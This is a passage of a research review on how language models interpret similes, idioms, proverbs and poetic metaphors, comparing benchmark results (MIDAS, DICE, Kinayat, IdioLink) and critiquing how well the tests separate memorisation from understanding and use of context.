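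| Model | Similes, direct | Similes, step by step | Idioms, direct | Idioms, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 53.5% | 58.6% | 83.7% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2-72B | 69.0% | 71.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 61.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.9% | 73.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.3% | 68.8% | 82.1% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 78.8% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 76.9% | 77.8% | 92.3% | 91.3% |

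Reasoning helped much more with similes than with idioms. This makes sense if a model has to work out a new simile but can recall what a proverb means. GPT-4o mini gained the most, 16 points, while the models that were already good at similes gained only one or two. However, only the reasoning prompt included a worked example, so some of the gain may come from the example.

The table also shows far higher scores for idioms than for similes, mostly because the two tests cover different languages. The simile test includes Kannada, Sundanese, Javanese and Swahili, for which models have little training data, while the idiom test includes Chinese, German and Russian. In the only three languages that are in both tests, the best scores were 94.3% for similes and 99.0% for idioms in English, 92.5% and 92.0% in Indonesian, and 92.6% and 96.4% in Persian.

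Even these small differences may not be due to the figures of speech, because the idioms come with a conversation and the similes stand alone. In one idiom item, someone asks to borrow a pen, the other person asks for a notebook in return, and the first replies, "Fair exchange is no robbery." The question is whether the first person will lend the notebook. A reader could guess the answer from the conversation without knowing the proverb. The Persian similes may also suit language models better than similes that people wrote from scratch, because GPT-4o drafted them and native speakers then corrected them.

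### Metaphors from poetry

Choosing between two opposite interpretations is easier than producing one. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 Davinci finish sentences such as "His temper was a marshmallow. That is to say," only 50.8% of its interpretations were correct, even though they accepted any sensible answer, not just the one intended by the worker who wrote the expression. Davinci wrongly interpreted the marshmallow sentence to mean that the man was very easily angered. It produced four interpretations of each expression, and in 37.7% of cases some of them contradicted each other.

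Ichien and colleagues gave GPT-4 a harder version of this task a year later. They took 55 metaphors from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Serbian poems, had them translated into English and reduced each to a sentence like "A cemetery is a sad theatre". GPT-4 and 39 American psychology students wrote interpretations. Three other students, who didn't know that an AI was involved, rated each interpretation from 0 to 2. GPT-4 had a higher average score than any of the 39 students, but its lead over them as a group was barely statistically significant.

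The researchers checked with unusual care whether the metaphors were new to GPT-4. They gave it the titles of the 65 poems, and its answers indicated that it could analyse 14 of them. They then showed it those 14 with the metaphorical lines removed and asked it to fill the gaps, but it couldn't restore any of the lines.

They also searched for the English translations online and found 19 of the 55 in texts from before 2022. They could therefore compare expressions a model may have seen with expressions it probably hadn't, a comparison missing from the fine-tuning benchmarks. GPT-4 did somewhat better on the 19, but so did the students, and the researchers found no sign that GPT-4's performance depended on them more than the students' did.

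The study tested only one model on 55 metaphors, so it could have missed a moderate difference. A web search is also a crude way to check what was in the training data. Testers might instead use surprisal, which measures how low a probability a model assigns to the words of an expression, but *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between surprisal and people's judgements of how novel a metaphor is.

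Ichien and colleagues found a more specific similarity between GPT-4 and the students when they reversed the metaphors. The students often interpreted "A butterfly is a man" as if it said that a man is a butterfly. They switched reversed metaphors back like this 50% of the time and GPT-4 did so 56% of the time, and GPT-4 tended to do it for the same metaphors (a correlation of .79). A general talent for fluent sentences explains the high ratings more easily than it explains this similarity.

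The ratings are a fairly lenient test. The raters judged whether an interpretation fitted the metaphor, not whether it matched what the poet meant, so safe answers can score well. For "Love is radiance", GPT-4 wrote of a "glowing warmth that illuminates and uplifts our lives", an answer that requires little more than the usual associations of love and light. The students were working for course credit and may not have tried very hard.

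The same study tested GPT-4 on eight whole poems, six of them unpublished and the others too recent to be in its training data. Koon Woon, a poet and editor, graded the interpretations without being told where they came from. He had written some of the poems, so he knew what those were supposed to mean. He rated seven interpretations "excellent" and one "good", but he found them weak on how a poem feels to a reader and guessed that a program might have written them.

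Some metaphors may depend on experience that text conveys poorly. Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which researchers asked people and GPT which colours they associated with words that have no established colour. Colourblind and colour-seeing adults gave very similar answers. GPT's answers were consistent with one another but differed considerably from those of both groups. Yet in Fig-QA, the fine-tuned RoBERTa did best on visual comparisons, getting 94.1% of them right. Most of those comparisons probably rely on facts that people often write down, such as that coal is dark.

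Open-ended interpretations take a lot of work to grade, so researchers increasingly use other models to grade them. *Can ChatGPT Really Understand Modern Chinese Poetry?* (2026) describes models grading GPT-4's interpretations of poems by the same rules as human judges. *Poller* (2026) reports that such grades were not close to human grades on any aspect of understanding, possibly because surface features such as unusual words influenced the models' grades. For Moroccan figurative expressions, by contrast, *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* found enough agreement between model and human judgements to use models for comparing systems.

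## How can a memorised idiom be told apart from an understood one?

A model is unlikely to have memorised a newly written simile, but it may well have learned an established idiom in training. Outsiders can rarely check the training data, so researchers look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour.

The most common check is the completion test, in which researchers give the model an idiom without its last word, such as "every cloud has a silver", and see whether it supplies "lining". If it does, they count the idiom as memorised. They can then compare how well the model interprets idioms it can and can't complete. However, a model can store an idiom's wording, its meaning or both, and the completion test only checks the wording.

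### Endings that are hard to guess

A correct ending is evidence of memory only if the model couldn't easily have guessed it. *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms* (Haviv, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) sets two conditions. The phrase must have only one right ending, whatever text comes before it, and that ending must depend on the whole phrase. "Crying over spilt" meets both. Someone who had never heard the idiom might finish it with "wine" or "juice", and neither "crying over" nor "over spilt" alone suggests "milk". "It's raining cats and" fails the second condition, because a model could guess "dogs" from how often the two animals are mentioned together.

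The researchers collected English idioms from three datasets, including MAGPIE, and from a website for learners of English. They removed idioms of fewer than four words, since "break a" could lead to "promise" as easily as to "leg". They also removed an idiom if at least three of four language models could supply its last word from a fragment of the phrase, which ruled out "go back to the drawing board". Finally, they removed idioms whose last word was close in meaning to an earlier one. This left 814 idioms, less than half the original collection. The larger of two GPT-2 models completed 48.2% of them, and the larger of two BERT models 37.5%.

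*Are Multilingual LLMs Culturally-Diverse Reasoners?* (2023), which introduced MAPS, uses the same test for proverbs in six languages. Its reasoning is that proverbs have fixed wording, so a model that can finish one has probably seen it in pretraining.

### What recall looks like inside a model

GPT-2 and BERT process text in a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the numbers that represent the text. Haviv and colleagues converted these numbers into word probabilities after every layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. This let them see at which layer the word that the model eventually chose became a serious candidate.

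For completed idioms, this happened in two steps. In the lower layers, the word climbed from thousands of places down the list to near the top, but its probability stayed close to zero. In the larger GPT-2, the probability was still below 0.1 around layer 20. The probability then rose steeply, to an average of more than 0.6 in all the models. For idioms the model got wrong, and for short passages from Wikipedia, the steps were less distinct and the final probability was only about 0.2.

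The researchers also switched off parts of the smaller GPT-2 while it completed 100 memorised idioms. This often changed the answer in the early layers but rarely in the upper ones. They conclude that the model retrieves the phrase early and that later layers mostly add confidence.

The two steps could be a sign of certainty rather than memory. The researchers chose idioms with only one right ending, while most passages from Wikipedia could continue in several ways. A model can also be certain of a word without recalling anything from training, for example when it repeats a name from earlier in the sentence. If the two steps also appeared in such cases, they couldn't be used to identify memory.

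Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tried to separate memory from reasoning inside two small models in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, a later study of idioms in 18 languages. They compared each model's internal activity on prompts that required reasoning with its activity on prompts that required recall, then pushed the model slightly towards one or the other while it answered questions. Pushing it towards reasoning raised accuracy by about 0.4 points on average, and pushing it towards recall raised it by 0.4 to 0.8 points. The researchers take this as a sign that memory and reasoning work together.

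Chance is a simpler explanation. For each language and task, the researchers used the best-performing of at least 15 layers. Most of the languages have only about 100 idioms, so one more right answer can raise a score by a whole point. Keeping the best of many small changes can make pushes in opposite directions both appear to help.

### Interpreting idioms with and without the ending

In *Memorization or Reasoning?*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) combined the completion test with a test of meaning. Their dataset, MIDAS, contains 64,660 idioms in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish, mostly from dictionaries. For most languages, GPT-4o or its smaller version tidied the definitions before people checked them.

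Each question asks for an idiom's meaning and offers five options, all of them meanings of idioms in the dataset. Two of the wrong options resemble the right answer, and the other two resemble the idiom's literal wording. The researchers asked every question three times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and gave credit only if the model was right all three times. A model that picked an option at random each time would get credit for about one question in 125, while one that picked a meaning at random and stuck to it would get credit for one in five.

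This strictness is useful because some models favour an answer because of its position. *Beyond Understanding* (Attia, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models to choose between two explanations of Arabic proverbs. Mistral-7B was right 92.9% of the time when the correct explanation came first and 24.8% when it came second.

Two of the wrong answers in MIDAS resemble the right one, so three of the five options tend to be similar. A model could guess among those three without reading the idiom and be right about a third of the time, which is still far below most of the scores.

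For the completion test, Kim and colleagues used filters much like those of Haviv and colleagues. They also excluded idioms that differ only in the last word, such as "back in the day" and "back in the game". Of the 9,766 English idioms, 2,114 remained for GPT-4o, which completed 67.2% of them. In Korean, it completed only 26.1%. The researchers then took equal numbers of completed and uncompleted idioms in each language, 731 of each for GPT-4o and 682 of each for Qwen2.5-32B, and compared the model's accuracy on their meanings:

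| Language | GPT-4o, completed | GPT-4o, not completed | Qwen2.5-32B, completed | Qwen2.5-32B, not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.44% | 90.42% | 93.40% | 77.57% |
| German | 92.20% | 85.64% | 82.99% | 70.09% |
| Chinese | 93.43% | 80.03% | 92.08% | 87.83% |
| Korean | 83.31% | 72.91% | 62.17% | 51.17% |
| Arabic | 80.98% | 73.87% | 78.89% | 66.72% |
| Turkish | 85.91% | 72.37% | 54.40% | 44.43% |

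The study also tested DeepSeek-V3 and Aya-Expanse-32B. In every language, all four models did better on the idioms they could complete, by 3.8 to 15.8 points, and every difference was statistically significant.

GPT-4o's accuracy on English idioms fell by only six points when it couldn't supply the ending. At first sight, this makes it look much more like Model B, which interprets every idiom, than like Model A, which guesses when memory fails. Kim and colleagues conclude that models take a "hybrid approach", using memory where they can and working out the meaning where they can't. This conclusion depends on the uncompleted idioms being unfamiliar to the model.

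### What the completion test can and can't prove

A model can complete an idiom correctly without being able to identify its meaning. Qwen chose the wrong meaning for 38% of the Korean idioms it could complete and 46% of the Turkish ones. GPT-4o chose the right meaning more often for Turkish idioms it couldn't complete than Qwen did for Turkish idioms it could complete.

The opposite mistake is a bigger problem for the conclusion about Model B because, as Haviv and colleagues acknowledge, a wrong ending doesn't prove that the model has no memory of the idiom. The phrase may have appeared a few times in the training data, enough for the model to learn roughly what it means but not enough to make the correct last word its top prediction. The English idioms in MIDAS come with their definitions from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary that was very likely in GPT-4o's training data. A model that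 had learned nine out of ten of these definitions would do about as well on the uncompleted idioms as GPT-4o did.

Language models can often pick the right meaning of a proverb even when they can't complete its wording. Attia and colleagues had 22 models complete proverbs and then choose between two explanations of each. On average, the models completed 75.43% of the English proverbs but only 10.65% of the Arabic ones. They chose the right explanation for 90.86% of the English proverbs and 86.57% of the Arabic ones.

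The researchers suggest that the models can reason about proverbs they haven't memorised. That may be true, but the completion scores probably exaggerate how much better the models remember the English proverbs than the Arabic ones. The researchers tested every proverb, including those with endings that are easy to guess, and the English ones are longer, so they give more clues. The Arabic proverbs come from 20 varieties of the language, some of which have no standard spelling. Moroccan Arabic is one of these, according to *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija*. A model could remember such a proverb and still be marked wrong for spelling the last word differently. And with only two explanations to choose from, a model that guessed would be right half the time.

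Models do better on idioms they can complete, but this does not show that remembering the wording helps them to find the meaning, although Kim and colleagues call memorisation a useful shortcut. Common idioms give a model more chances to learn both, so it could do better on the idioms it can complete without ever using the stored wording. Comparing idioms that are equally common online would help to separate the two explanations.

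Comparisons between models are even less reliable, because Kim and colleagues did not measure them all in the same way. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 five attempts at each ending, but with settings that make a model give nearly the same answer every time. For Qwen and Aya, whose probabilities they could see, they counted an idiom as memorised if the start of the right word was among the five most likely continuations. By these measures, Aya had memorised 80.4% of its English idioms and GPT-4o 67.2%. The researchers suggest that larger models may not memorise more idioms, but Aya could pass with its fifth most likely continuation, whereas GPT-4o usually had to get the ending right with its first.

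### Transparent idioms, example sentences and reasoning

If models work out some meanings from the words, they should do better on transparent idioms than on opaque ones. To test this, Kim and colleagues showed each model every idiom with its meaning and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how easily the meaning could be inferred from the words. In every language, each model gave higher ratings to the idioms it had interpreted correctly than to those it had got wrong. GPT-4o's average ratings in English were 2.69 for the idioms it got right and 2.09 for those it got wrong. Aya's averages in Turkish hardly differed, at 3.12 and 3.07.

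Because each model rated the idioms itself, it may have rated an idiom as transparent because it had already learned the meaning, just as people tended to give familiar idioms higher ratings in Nordmann and Jambazova's study. Guesses from people who don't know the idioms would be a better measure of transparency. The test should also use only idioms that the model can't complete.

Example sentences provide stronger evidence that models can interpret idioms. Kim and colleagues tested about 3,700 idioms per language, with and without a sentence showing how the idiom is used. They left out Arabic because their source had no example sentences for it.

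| Language | GPT-4o, idiom alone | GPT-4o, with a sentence | Qwen2.5-32B, idiom alone | Qwen2.5-32B, with a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91.53% | 95.22% | 84.86% | 93.85% |
| German | 88.29% | 94.63% | 73.83% | 90.02% |
| Chinese | 90.61% | 93.34% | 92.58% | 94.63% |
| Korean | 75.93% | 92.42% | 51.46% | 82.14% |
| Turkish | 71.24% | 90.72% | 37.34% | 69.21% |

The sentence helped most where the model had done worst. Qwen gained more than 30 points in both Korean and Turkish. A model that could only look up stored meanings should have gained much less, so Qwen was probably inferring many of the idioms' meanings from the sentence, much as Cooper's second-language readers did.

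However, as in the story test, the context might reveal the answer even without the idiom. The sentence could also have helped the model retrieve a meaning that it had learned but couldn't produce from the phrase alone.

Step-by-step reasoning gave mixed results. When Kim and colleagues asked Qwen to think step by step in the language of the idiom, its accuracy rose in Korean and Turkish and fell in the other four. QwQ, a version of Qwen trained to reason, did best in all six languages when it was allowed to reason first. Without reasoning first, it did worse than the ordinary Qwen.

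QwQ's success could have come from working out idioms from their parts or from using written reasoning to search its memory, for instance by listing similar phrases until it reached a memorised one. The transcripts might show which it was doing. In the study by Khoshtab and colleagues, reasoning helped much less with idioms than with similes.

### Languages with less training text

Researchers can't remove an idiom from what GPT-4o has learned and then test whether it can still interpret the idiom. A rough substitute is to compare accuracy across languages, because models are trained on far more text in English than in Turkish or Yoruba. If a model can interpret an idiom only after being trained on it, accuracy should be lower in languages with less training text.

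It does fall in MIDAS, but the idioms also differ. The Korean ones come from a large national dictionary and may simply be more obscure than the English ones. A fairer comparison is between models answering the same questions:

| Model | Chinese | Korean | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.44% | 72.72% | 71.82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.65% | 55.64% | 62.52% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.35% | 51.39% | 40.31% |

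DeepSeek and Qwen, both from Chinese companies, beat GPT-4o in Chinese but were far behind it in Korean and Turkish. The most likely reason is that their training data had a larger share of Chinese than GPT-4o's did. Harder idioms in some languages can't explain why the models' order changes.

A model trained on little Turkish has learned fewer ordinary words as well as fewer idioms, so it might fail an idiom question because it can't process the answer options. The study by Almheiri and colleagues makes it possible to check this. Native speakers collected 2,278 commonly used idioms in 18 languages and dialects, which the researchers grouped by how much digital text exists in each. Chinese, Japanese and Russian are high-resource; Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic are medium-resource; and the other 12, including Yoruba, Kazakh and Javanese, are low-resource.

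One test, which the researchers call memorisation, asks for the figurative meaning of an idiom without any context. The four options are the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and a false version of each. The other test, which they call reasoning, has the same options but adds a sentence or conversation containing the idiom and gives the idiom's meaning in English.

| Model and test | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
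|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, idiom alone | 97.8% | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2, meaning supplied | 98.2% | 98.5% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, idiom alone | 98.8% | 97.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning supplied | 98.9% | 99.7% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 3 (27B), idiom alone | 96.4% | 86.9% | 67.3% |
| Gemma 3 (27B), meaning supplied | 97.5% | 98.9% | 91.2% |

The second test requires little reasoning because the prompt contains the answer in English, and the model only has to find the option that means the same thing. Results hardly differed between idioms in a sentence and idioms in a conversation, which suggests that the models relied mainly on the supplied meaning.

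The test is more useful as a check on whether a model can read the language. Gemma's accuracy in the low-resource languages rose from 67.3% to 91.2% once it was given the idioms' meanings, so it could usually understand the options and had mostly lacked knowledge of the idioms. In the high-resource languages, the meanings added only one point, because Gemma already knew nearly all of the idioms or could work them out.

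Some results differ sharply from the averages. On the study's main questions, which include the context but not the meaning, Gemma got 23.9% right in Yoruba, slightly worse than guessing. It probably has trouble with Yoruba in general, not just with idioms.

Even when the test gives the idiom alone, a model can answer correctly without having memorised it. It may work out a transparent idiom from its words. It can also reject the two literal options, since the question asks for a figurative meaning, and guess between the other two.

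The scores of some other open models in this study are unreliable. When given the meaning of each idiom, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 44.3% in the high-resource languages. It scored about 98% on the same task in the experiment on the models' internal activity, before the researchers had changed anything. A difference that large must come from how they ran the test, not from what the model knew about idioms.

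### Choosing a meaning and choosing an idiom

Someone who understands an idiom should be able to use it as well as define it. Attia and colleagues tested both with Kinayat, a set of 325 Egyptian Arabic idioms from a book published in 1949. To test use, they took 150 of the more familiar idioms and asked the model which of two idioms filled the gap in a sentence. GPT-4.1 drafted the sentences. A native speaker revised or replaced about half of them and picked a plausible wrong idiom for every sentence.

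The researchers compared this with two tests of meaning for the same 150 idioms. In both tests, the model chose between a correct and an incorrect explanation of the idiom. The idiom appeared alone in the first test and in a sentence in the second.

| Model | Choosing the meaning | Choosing the meaning, with a sentence | Choosing the idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.33% | 96.67% | 85.33% |
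| GPT-4o | 95.33% | 96.67% | 84.00% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.67% | 96.67% | 63.33% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.00% | 92.67% | 71.33% |
| Average of 22 models | 78.52% | 89.18% | 64.45% |

On average, the models were 14 points worse at choosing an idiom than at choosing a meaning. Attia and colleagues conclude that models often understand idioms that they can't use appropriately.

Llama chose the right meaning for 133 of the 150 idioms but the right idiom for only 95 of the sentences. The drop is surprisingly large, because a reader who knows just one of the two idioms should often be able to choose correctly by seeing whether it fits the gap. Either Llama couldn't apply what it knew, or some of the sentences suited both idioms. The study gives no human scores for the gap-filling test, so it is hard to tell which.

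Llama's scores also depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. Across all 325 idioms, it picked the correct explanation from two options 88.3% of the time. When they asked for the incorrect one instead, it succeeded only 55.1% of the time, although the question required the same knowledge. Some of its errors with the gaps may also have little to do with idioms.

Models found it harder to explain an idiom than to recognise the right explanation. GPT-4o chose the right meaning for 94% of the 325 idioms, but when it wrote its own explanations, another model gave them an average of 2.9 out of 5. The low score is unlikely to be just the result of harsh marking, because a human grader gave slightly lower marks than the grading model on a sample of explanations from all the models.

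*Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* reports a similar difference between choosing a translation of a figurative expression and writing one. In its multiple-choice test, the only wrong option is the literal translation. A model can therefore succeed by picking the less literal option, without understanding the expression.

Models can use an unfamiliar idiom better once they have its meaning. Kim and colleagues had Qwen and Aya write sentences with Korean and Turkish idioms that the models had consistently misinterpreted. GPT-4o rated the sentences as conveying the idiom's meaning better when the prompt included its definition. GPT-4o's ratings of such sentences had a rank correlation of .74 with human ratings when it was also given the definitions, but only .12 when it wasn't.

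Knowing an idiom's meaning doesn't help, and may mislead, when someone uses the phrase literally. Almheiri and colleagues included literal uses in their main test and tested native speakers on a tenth of the idioms in nine languages. Averaged across those languages, people got 97% of the figurative uses and 89% of the literal ones right. On the same items, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 95% and 59%. Some of the literal options fitted the conversations better than the sentences, which made the test harder for both people and Gemini, but people still scored 30 points higher on the literal uses.

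## Do models use the context or fall back on a default reading?

A model that has memorised an idiom still needs the rest of the sentence to tell whether the figurative meaning applies. Researchers test this with a contrastive design, in which the identical phrase appears in both literal and figurative sentences. "Against the grain" is literal in advice to carpenters about sanding wood, but figurative in a sentence about someone who gives in out of duty though "it still went against the grain". If a test has equal numbers of literal and figurative sentences, a model that always reads a phrase the same way gets half the answers right, however well it knows the idiom.

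A test of whether models use context should keep an idiom's form the same in its literal and figurative examples, because a change in form often reveals which meaning is intended. "He kicked the bucket" may mean that he died, but "He kicked the tin bucket angrily" is clearly about a bucket. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, point out that most literal uses in the *MAGPIE Corpus* involve changes of this kind, so a model could label them correctly from the change alone. They built the dataset DICE to remove this clue.

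### How the researchers built DICE

Mi and colleagues had GPT-4 write three sentences for each of 783 idioms, using the phrase literally and without changing it. Four annotators with training in linguistics accepted only 1,033 of the 2,349 sentences. They marked 465 as figurative because GPT-4 had used the phrase figuratively, as in a sentence about a hiker's "close call" near a cliff. They skipped another 462 because phrases such as "set eyes on" can hardly be used literally.

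This left 402 expressions. The researchers matched each expression's literal sentences with an equal number of figurative ones from existing collections, mainly MAGPIE. DICE has 2,066 sentences in total, about five per expression. For each sentence, the researchers asked every model whether the expression was figurative or literal. They worded the question in three ways and averaged the results.

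They scored the answers by three rules. Let N be the number of expressions. For each expression e, let F(e) be 1 if the model gets all the figurative sentences right and 0 if it doesn't, and let L(e) be the same for the literal sentences. Then:

- Accuracy = correct answers / number of sentences
- Lenient consistency = sum of (F(e) + L(e)) / 2N
- Strict consistency = sum of (F(e) × L(e)) / N

Suppose an expression has three literal and three figurative sentences, and a model gets all the literal ones and two of the figurative ones right. The model's accuracy on that expression is 83%. It gets half a point for lenient consistency and nothing for strict consistency.

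These are some of the results without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Accuracy, figurative | Accuracy, literal | Lenient, figurative | Lenient, literal | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.63% | 88.25% | 78.52% | 80.02% | 60.36% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.72% | 86.13% | 81.84% | 72.64% | 57.55% |
| GPT-4o | 87.05% | 87.30% | 69.49% | 71.06% | 48.59% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 79.05% | 70.02% | 82.59% | 44.36% | 32.84% |
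| Llama 2 70B | 76.28% | 56.64% | 93.20% | 24.54% | 21.81% |
| Flan-T5-Small | 0.51% | 66.72% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |

The first two columns are probably F1 scores, not accuracies. Flan-T5-Small got every literal sentence right, so its literal accuracy must be 100%, not the 66.72% listed. A model that always answers "literal" would have an F1 score of 66.7%, because F1 also penalises a model for giving an answer too often.

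For the two best Llama models this makes little difference, but it hides how much better Llama 2 did on figurative sentences than on literal ones. Its overall accuracy of 69.62% implies that it got roughly 98% of the figurative sentences and 40% of the literal ones right, which is strong evidence that it defaulted to the figurative reading.

### What a low strict score means

Mi and colleagues conclude that the models don't use context effectively. They argue that a model that relied on context would score about equally well under all three rules. However, any model that makes occasional mistakes will lose points as the rules get stricter. If a model is right 88% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all five sentences right is 0.88⁵, or about 53%. Llama 3.1's strict score of 60% is higher than that.

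A model that falls back on default readings would get a higher strict score than this with the same accuracy. For example, if it read 24% of the expressions the same way every time and judged the other 76% perfectly, it would get half of the sentences in the first group wrong. Its accuracy would also be 88%, but its strict score would be 76%.

The same two calculations are possible for each model, using its overall accuracy and the average of 5.14 sentences per expression:

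| Model | Overall accuracy | Strict score if errors were unrelated | Strict score if all errors came from fixed readings | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.45% | 53% | 77% | 60% |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.00% | 49% | 74% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 84.33% | 42% | 69% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.54% | 24% | 51% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.62% | 16% | 39% | 22% |

All five models fall between the two extremes, so their errors are somewhat concentrated in particular expressions. Default readings would cause this, but so would some expressions being harder than others. To tell these two causes apart, researchers could check whether a model gives the same answer to every sentence containing an expression it sometimes gets wrong.

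Overall accuracy is better evidence of whether a model uses context than the strict score is. A model that ignored the words around the idiom could not get more than half of DICE right, so Llama 3.1 must have used them for most of its answers.

The way the researchers built DICE may have made its literal sentences easier to recognise. GPT-4 wrote these sentences, which average 15.4 words, while the figurative ones come from ordinary texts and average 28.1. The models weren't trained on DICE, so they couldn't have learned from it that short sentences are literal. But GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences to make their meaning obvious, and the annotators removed ambiguous sentences, so literal uses in ordinary text may be harder to recognise. One way to check would be to have GPT-4 write the figurative sentences as well.

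A default answer doesn't always come from a memorised idiom, either. Without an example, Flan-T5-XL got all the figurative sentences right for 91% of expressions and all the literal ones for 13%. When Mi and colleagues added an example to the prompt, showing "play with fire" first in a figurative sentence and then in a literal one, the scores changed to 0.1% and 99.8%. The model may have just repeated the last answer in the example, since it can't have lost the meanings of hundreds of idioms. The same example raised GPT-4o's strict score from 48.59% to 63.52%.

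### Common idioms and likely sentences

If models rely on memory, they might do better on idioms they have seen more often. Mi and colleagues estimated how common each expression is using a 52-billion-word collection of web pages. For nine of the 13 models, they found no consistent relationship between frequency and overall accuracy. With more common expressions, the models tended to do better on the literal sentences and worse on the figurative ones, and the two effects cancelled out.

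The researchers suggest that models have seen common expressions in both senses and fall back on the literal one. But the counts don't separate the two senses. A phrase may be common because people often use it literally, and it would be reasonable for a model that has learned this to favour the literal reading.

They also tested whether models do better on sentences that they find more probable. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words (or pieces of words), each given everything before it. In logarithms, this becomes a sum:

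log P(sentence) = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + … + log P(last word | all earlier words)

The Llama models were more accurate on sentences with higher probabilities, especially literal ones. For the Flan-T5 models, the relationship was weak or reversed. Every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, so the Llama result could partly mean that shorter sentences are easier. Using a per-word average instead of a total would help to rule this out.

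### Later results on literal uses

Phelps and colleagues tested open models on DICE in 2025. Qwen2.5-32B scored a macro-F1 of 0.873, while the version trained to reason scored 0.866. Llama-70B improved from 0.816 to 0.857 with reasoning.

The researchers read samples of the models' reasoning to see where it went wrong. The larger models usually defined the idiom correctly, even when their final answer was wrong. They mostly made mistakes when deciding whether that meaning fitted the sentence. Giving smaller models definitions had helped on *FLUTE* but made no significant difference on DICE.

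Some of the remaining errors came from wrong labels or ambiguous sentences. The researchers checked 15 wrong answers on DICE from each of the three largest reasoning models, and for each model they judged six or seven of the answers valid for one of these reasons. If this small sample is representative, the 32-billion-parameter model's true error rate was about 7% instead of 13%. Independent errors at the 7% rate would give a strict score of about 69%, so even a few bad labels can make a model look much less consistent.

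Newer models have done far worse on a test with a less direct question. In their study of 18 languages, Almheiri and colleagues put each idiom in a sentence or conversation and asked "What does the phrase mean?", with four possible answers. To measure each model's default reading, they asked the same question without context and offered only the correct figurative and literal meanings. In the table, a preference of +100 means the model always chose the figurative meaning, and −100 means it always chose the literal one. The accuracies are for the questions with context in Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

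| Model | Preference without context, all languages | Figurative uses | Literal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +79.4 | 98.6% | 40.2% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | +57.4 | 96.9% | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | +54.9 | 97.0% | 35.2% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | −2.1 | 79.4% | 67.0% |

The three models with a strong preference for figurative meanings were nearly perfect on figurative uses and wrong on most literal ones. Mixtral had no such preference and did much better on literal uses. In the low-resource languages, it got only 35.7% of the figurative uses right, so its better results on literal uses may be partly because it had not learned the figurative meanings.

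Some of the literal options fit the sentences poorly, but this explains little of the result, because GPT-5.2 did hardly better on conversations in these languages (67.1%) than on sentences (65.1%). About half the questions were figurative, and it got nearly all of those right, so its accuracy on literal uses in conversations must have been only about 37%.

The wording of the question is a more likely cause. "What does the phrase mean?" could be a question about the idiom in general, so the figurative meaning would be a reasonable answer. But native speakers usually understood that they should use the context. On a sample of the Russian questions, they scored 99%, while the better of GPT-5.2 and Gemini scored 65% and the best open model scored 86%.

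GPT-5.2 is probably no worse at understanding sentences than GPT-4o, which recognised most of the literal uses in DICE. The two tests use different languages and sentences, but they also ask different questions, and the DICE prompt tells the model that the phrase may be literal. Models may be able to use context when prompted to check it, but still give the figurative meaning otherwise. Asking both questions about the same sentences would test this. Models stronger than GPT-5.2 were available by late 2026, and they may behave differently.

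### Finding the same meaning in other words

A model can recognise that an idiom is figurative without knowing what it means. *IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tests both abilities by having models search for texts with the same meaning as a given text. A search that starts from a figurative use of "break the ice" should find texts about easing tension between people, even if they don't contain the phrase, and should leave out texts about breaking actual ice.

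The benchmark uses 107 idioms from MAGPIE that are often literal as well as figurative. For each idiom, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 100 short texts on ten topics, such as politics and food:

- 40 use the phrase literally.
- 20 use it figuratively.
- 20 are copies of those figurative texts with the idiom replaced by an explanation.
- 20 express the same idea in an independent text without the idiom.

Another Gemini model wrote 20 search queries per idiom, half of them literal. A literal query should find the idiom's 40 literal texts, and a figurative query should find the other 60. The whole collection has 10,700 texts and 2,140 queries. People checked part of it, including every text that an automatic checker had flagged.

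The researchers tested 24 embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The main score, R-Precision, is the share of correct texts among the top 40 results for a literal search or the top 60 for a figurative one.

Each model searched in four ways. It used the whole search text or only the numbers for the phrase itself, which still reflect the surrounding words. It tried each with and without an instruction that pointed out the phrase and asked for texts with an equivalent meaning.

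| Model | Whole text | Whole text, with instruction | Phrase only | Phrase only, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 9.6% | 15.1% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| GritLM-7B | 13.9% | 49.5% | 32.8% | 57.4% |
| InstructOR-xl | 23.6% | 31.8% | 56.0% | 59.1% |
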